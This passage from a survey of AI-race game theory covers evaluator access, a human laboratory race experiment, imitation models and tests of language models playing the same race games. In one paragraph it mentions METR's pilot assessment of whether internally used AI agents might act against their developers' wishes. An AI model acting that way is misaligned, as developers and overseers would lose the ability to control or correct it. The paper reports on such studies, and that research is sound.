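In their model, an evaluator that reported internal progress at once would remove the secret racer's advantage even if deployment still took years. The rival would speed up immediately, both firms' faster models would reach the market together, and the breach would be worth 0.357 instead of 0.4 at a hazard of 0.8. Pacing would then hold at any deployment lag. In the yearly example with δ = 0.76, an evaluator that raised no false alarms would need only about a 32 per cent chance each year of catching a secret racer.

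An evaluation shortens the delay before rivals can respond only if they see the findings, though a private report may still make the evaluated company safer. The report should also focus on conduct. Confirming whether a developer has stayed within an agreed limit supports a threat to retaliate, while publishing exact capabilities could also show two close rivals how little they need to do to get ahead.

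Evidence from 2026 shows that some access is possible. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot assessments of frontier risk, and says they gave it access to their models. Fudenberg and Koh cite one of its reports, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. The report covered February and March 2026 and appeared on 19 May, about seven weeks after the period ended.

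Seven weeks is short, since restraint in the yearly example can survive delays of several years when the race is expected to last a decade. But that report assessed whether internal agents might act against their developers' wishes, not how fast a company is advancing. A voluntary pilot is also little evidence of whether an evaluator would find a programme that a company wanted to hide. METR's list includes no Chinese developer, so these arrangements do not yet shorten the delay in the rivalry between the US and China.

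## How people and language models play repeated races

The equilibria in the earlier models require players to know what they would do after every possible history. Few people calculate that far ahead, so researchers have had people and language models play small AI race games and recorded their choices.

### A laboratory race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose yearly payoffs served earlier as an example of deadlock. Two players each run a company. In every round, each player chooses either safe development (restraint), which moves the company 1 step forward, or unsafe development (racing), which moves it 1.5 steps.

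The companies share a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speed, and safe work costs 1. Two safe companies earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 4/2 = 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 and its rival earns 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6.

The race has the uncertain end described earlier, with at least five rounds and an average of nine. Whoever has gone further wins 100, and a tie splits the prize. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then face a chance of a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Each player's chance is the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk p.

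Domingos and Han first compare two fixed plans, always safe and always unsafe. If both players are always safe, each expects 50 + 9 = 59. An always-unsafe player expects (1−p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1−p) against an always-safe rival and (1−p)(50 + 18) = 68(1−p) against an always-unsafe one. An always-safe player expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 against an always-unsafe rival. Both players always playing safe is therefore an equilibrium when 59 ≥ 121.6(1−p), or p ≥ 0.515. Both always playing unsafe is an equilibrium when 68(1−p) ≥ 5.4, or p ≤ 0.921.

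| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Both unsafe |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Both safe, or both unsafe |

At 60 and 90 per cent this is a stag hunt, and safe play is the sole equilibrium only above 92.1 per cent. But these are Nash equilibria of a game in which each player picks one of two plans at the start and keeps to it, whereas players in the experiment can switch in any round.

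### Why nobody should stay safe

To see the effect of switching, suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and B plays safe from now on. A can either stay safe or make a one-shot deviation, playing unsafe for one round and then safe again.

| A's position | A stays safe | A is unsafe once |
|---|---|---|
| Level, before round one | 59 | 97.4 |
| Half a step behind, before round two | 8.6 | 53.0 |
| A full step behind, before round three | 8.2 | 9.6 |
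| Half a step ahead, before round two | 97.4 | 85.6 |

A player who is a full step behind gains 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 from one unsafe round and still loses the race. Because losers face no setback, this gain is the same at any maximum risk. A player half a step behind can tie with one unsafe round, and only a leader does better by staying safe. The pair of always-safe plans is therefore not subgame-perfect. It is not even a Nash equilibrium of the full game, since a player who starts level can win outright with one unsafe round.

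Even if both players threaten to punish any breach as harshly as they can, no equilibrium keeps both safe to the end at any of the three risk levels. Suppose both plan to stay safe throughout. A player who instead turns unsafe in round five, the first round that might be the last, and stays unsafe gets half a step ahead, and its rival can never close the gap. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, deviating in this way is worth at least 64.5 whatever the rival does afterwards, compared with 59 for staying safe. The smallest lead wins the whole prize for certain, whereas racing alone in the running example only improves a player's odds.

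Domingos and Han reach a milder conclusion by adding two plans that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe (tit-for-tat) and one starting unsafe. With these plans included, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Tit-for-tat is the only equilibrium at 90 per cent risk, but only because none of the four plans waits until round five to turn unsafe.

### What the participants did

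Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each played one race against a stranger, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After each round, participants saw both players' choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The prize of 100 was worth £2.

From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 64 per cent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 per cent of the time at each of the other two. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent risk than at 60, but they were not. Participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

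The gap between the 10 per cent risk group and the other two groups is weak evidence that risk affects how people play. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group facing a 60 per cent risk. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

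The rival's behavior mattered much more to participants' choices than risk did. The odds that a participant chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Participants who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, which agrees with the one-shot calculation. But this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

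At the highest risk, a winner who was unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything. Participants behaved almost identically at 60 and 90 per cent risk, although their prospects were very different.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

Domingos and Han interpret these results with evolutionary game theory, which models a population of players who copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) brought this approach to AI races in *To regulate or not*, and the laboratory race derives from their model.

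In the 2019 model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race. Now and then, one developer compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. If β is 0, a developer copies the other with a probability of 50 per cent. If β is 0.1 and the other developer earned 10 more, the probability is 73 per cent. A developer occasionally tries a strategy at random. The modeller then calculates the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

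Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback with probability p. When the final prize is close and far outweighs the yearly profits, only the prize matters. If payoffs per round are scaled so that two safe developers get 1 each, two unsafe developers get s(1−p) each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 2s(1−p), and the safe one gets almost nothing.

Safe development is better for the developers as a group if 1 > s(1−p), or p > 1 − 1/s. But it spreads by imitation only if it does better in a population split evenly between the two strategies, which requires 1 > 3s(1−p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where the group would be better off safe but unsafe development takes over. They argue that regulation should target this zone, because below it unsafe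 development is better for all the developers and above it they become safe anyway. But these comparisons include only the developers' payoffs, so a low-risk race could still be bad for the public.

The prediction for imitators differs from the equilibrium calculation in part of the dilemma zone. When developers choose between the two fixed plans, both playing always safe is a Nash equilibrium if 1 ≥ 2s(1−p), which here means p is at least 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent, two calculating developers could both be safe if each expected the other to be, but a population of imitators would still end up unsafe. Imitation selects the risk-dominant strategy, and risk dominance was also the better predictor of cooperation in Dal Bó and Fréchette's laboratory data.

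For the laboratory race the corresponding thresholds are 51.5 and 66 per cent, so the two theories make different predictions at a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The participants' choices do not show which theory is right. With all four plans and strong imitation, the evolutionary model produces 99 per cent unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest, whereas people played unsafe between 56 and 64 per cent of the time at all three levels. Domingos and Han get their best fit with β = 0.01, at which a player copies someone who earned 50 more only 62 per cent of the time. With that much noise, it is hard to attribute the fit to the incentives of the race.

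When the prize is very far away, the 2019 model supports the opposite recommendation. Yearly profits then matter most, and safe development spreads when customers are likely to find out about unsafe work. At low risk, the developers would earn more by taking chances. Adding developers widens the dilemma zone in both cases.

Later models vary the connections between developers and the rules for punishment. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks. Unsafe play falls sharply when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, but changes little when developers are arranged in a regular grid. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers choose whether to sign a pledge, and only those who sign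 and then break it are punished. This improves safety in the dilemma zone without penalising risk-taking where it is beneficial. The punishments slow the offender, and some also slow the punisher, so a developer that looked ahead might not carry them out.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) adds regulators and users to the population, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who advise users on whom to trust. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this literature for concentrating on races with a single winner and neglecting the social setting of AI development.

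Subgame perfection requires players to know the payoffs, foresee each other's replies and stay rational after every history. Imitation models require none of this, but they need many players, repeated races and visible results. They may suit hundreds of companies that build successive products. They suit a single race to AGI between two states much less, because nobody can copy the winner's strategy once the race is over.

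### Language models in the same race

Language models have no money at stake, but experimenters can run them through the same race many times. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play it, each against a copy of itself. They tested five of the models at all three risk levels in one series of races, with these rates of unsafe play:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
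|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human averages, but the rival's last move was one of the worst predictors of its choices and by far the best predictor of people's. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that resembled people in this respect, although it was unsafe in just 22 per cent of the first five rounds.

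Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in almost every low-risk decision and almost no high-risk one. It averaged 33 per cent unsafe choices over the first five rounds, which fits a player that is unsafe only at the lowest of the three risk levels. Such a player would follow the better equilibrium between the two fixed plans, but would miss the 64.5 available from turning unsafe in round five.

Pham and colleagues' main finding is that people played in more varied ways than GPT-5 nano. They sorted the opening five rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three. Sixty runs of one model are therefore closer to one player observed sixty times than to sixty different people.

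A model can also produce sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the comparison, so its errors do not show that the stronger models followed the game as poorly.

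The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the stronger models too. A sentence describing the company's executive as very fond of risk, instead of very cautious, raised their rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's rate of unsafe play in this game therefore reflects its instructions as much as any settled disposition.

#### Three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. The market is still worth 4 a round, so with k safe companies out of N, each safe one earns 4/(k + 1.5(N−k)) − 1 and each unsafe one earns 6/(k + 1.5(N−k)). If all are safe, each earns 0.33 with three companies, 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

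Repeating the calculation with the two fixed plans shows that safety is harder to sustain with more companies. With two companies, always safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 51.5 per cent. With three or more, that threshold is higher, and always unsafe is an equilibrium at any risk.

| Companies | Lowest maximum risk at which all-safe is an equilibrium | Unsafe play by GPT-5 nano | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4 nano |
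|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.5% | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 77.7% | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies increased. Without added instructions about the executive, GPT-5 nano was unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when it led or shared the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 nano. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, GPT-5 nano was unsafe more often in the lead than in last place, but this may be only because unsafe play had put it in the lead. The samples are small, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. Pham and colleagues also caution that changing the number of companies changes the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

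### What happens when players know the end

In the laboratory race, players do not know which round is last. When players know the last round, backward induction predicts racing from the start, and language models vary widely in how closely they follow this logic. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ten-year version of the running example.

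In the ten-round cooperation games, GPT-5 nano almost never cooperated, which is close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium of never cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds, stayed above 54 per cent until the ninth, and dropped to zero in the tenth. This resembles the best reply to a rival playing grim trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, when no punishment could follow. People cooperate in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds in such games, according to Affonso.

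More advanced models are not necessarily closer to the equilibrium. OpenAI's smallest models cooperated about half the time in the GPT-4o generation and almost never in the GPT-5 generation, while Google's models became more cooperative over a similar interval.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) told four language models only how the outcomes ranked, which was in the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Each game ended at the first attack. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When they knew that it had ten periods, all 80 games did, but the attack came after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods, whereas backward induction predicts it in the first period. Adding a third player raised the share of games with an attack to 81 per cent, and allowing non-binding messages lowered it to 43 per cent. Chupilkin does not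 claim that states would behave the same way.

Which theory applies depends on what the experimenter tells the players about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in about 90 per cent of moves through round 15 of a similar game. They did not know that round 15 was the last, so conditional cooperation could be an equilibrium. If they had known, their cooperation would have contradicted subgame perfection.

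### From the laboratory to firms and states

The most obvious difference between the laboratory race and a real one is that players compete for only a few pounds, but who gets hurt when something goes wrong may matter more. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the winner, so coming second is safe and a player who is behind can be reckless without consequence. If a disaster would ruin everyone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a trailing developer is not safe either. Domingos and Han chose private risk to isolate individual incentives, and they note that many real safety failures also harm others.

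Practice also matters, and their participants played only one race, while the cooperation rates that Dal Bó and Fréchette report come from players in their seventh repeated game. Newcomers may have misjudged the value of a half-step lead or not noticed that losers were safe. Firms and states will also run a race to AGI only once, but they have analysts, lawyers and years to think, so beginners' mistakes in a 20-minute task are a poor guide to the mistakes firms and states will make.

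The repeated models sustain restraint mostly through inspections, treaties, renegotiation and reputations that outlast the race, none of which is possible in nine rounds between strangers who cannot talk. The high rate of unsafe play is therefore weak evidence of whether two governments with such tools would race. The habit of responding to a rival's last move is more likely to carry over to governments, because Domingos and Han find it reported across repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. This habit supports the assumption, common to the grim trigger and tit-for-tat, that a visible breach provokes racing in return.

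Role-playing exercises allow negotiation, espionage and government intervention, but give researchers less control. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play states and technology companies. Races between companies generally emerged, and companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Cooperation usually required intervention from above, and deception was common even after agreements. The losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which resembles the sabotage that MAIM's supporters expect. These findings come from the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, and the game's stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The sessions had no fixed payoffs,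 so one cannot check whether a team's choice was a best response.
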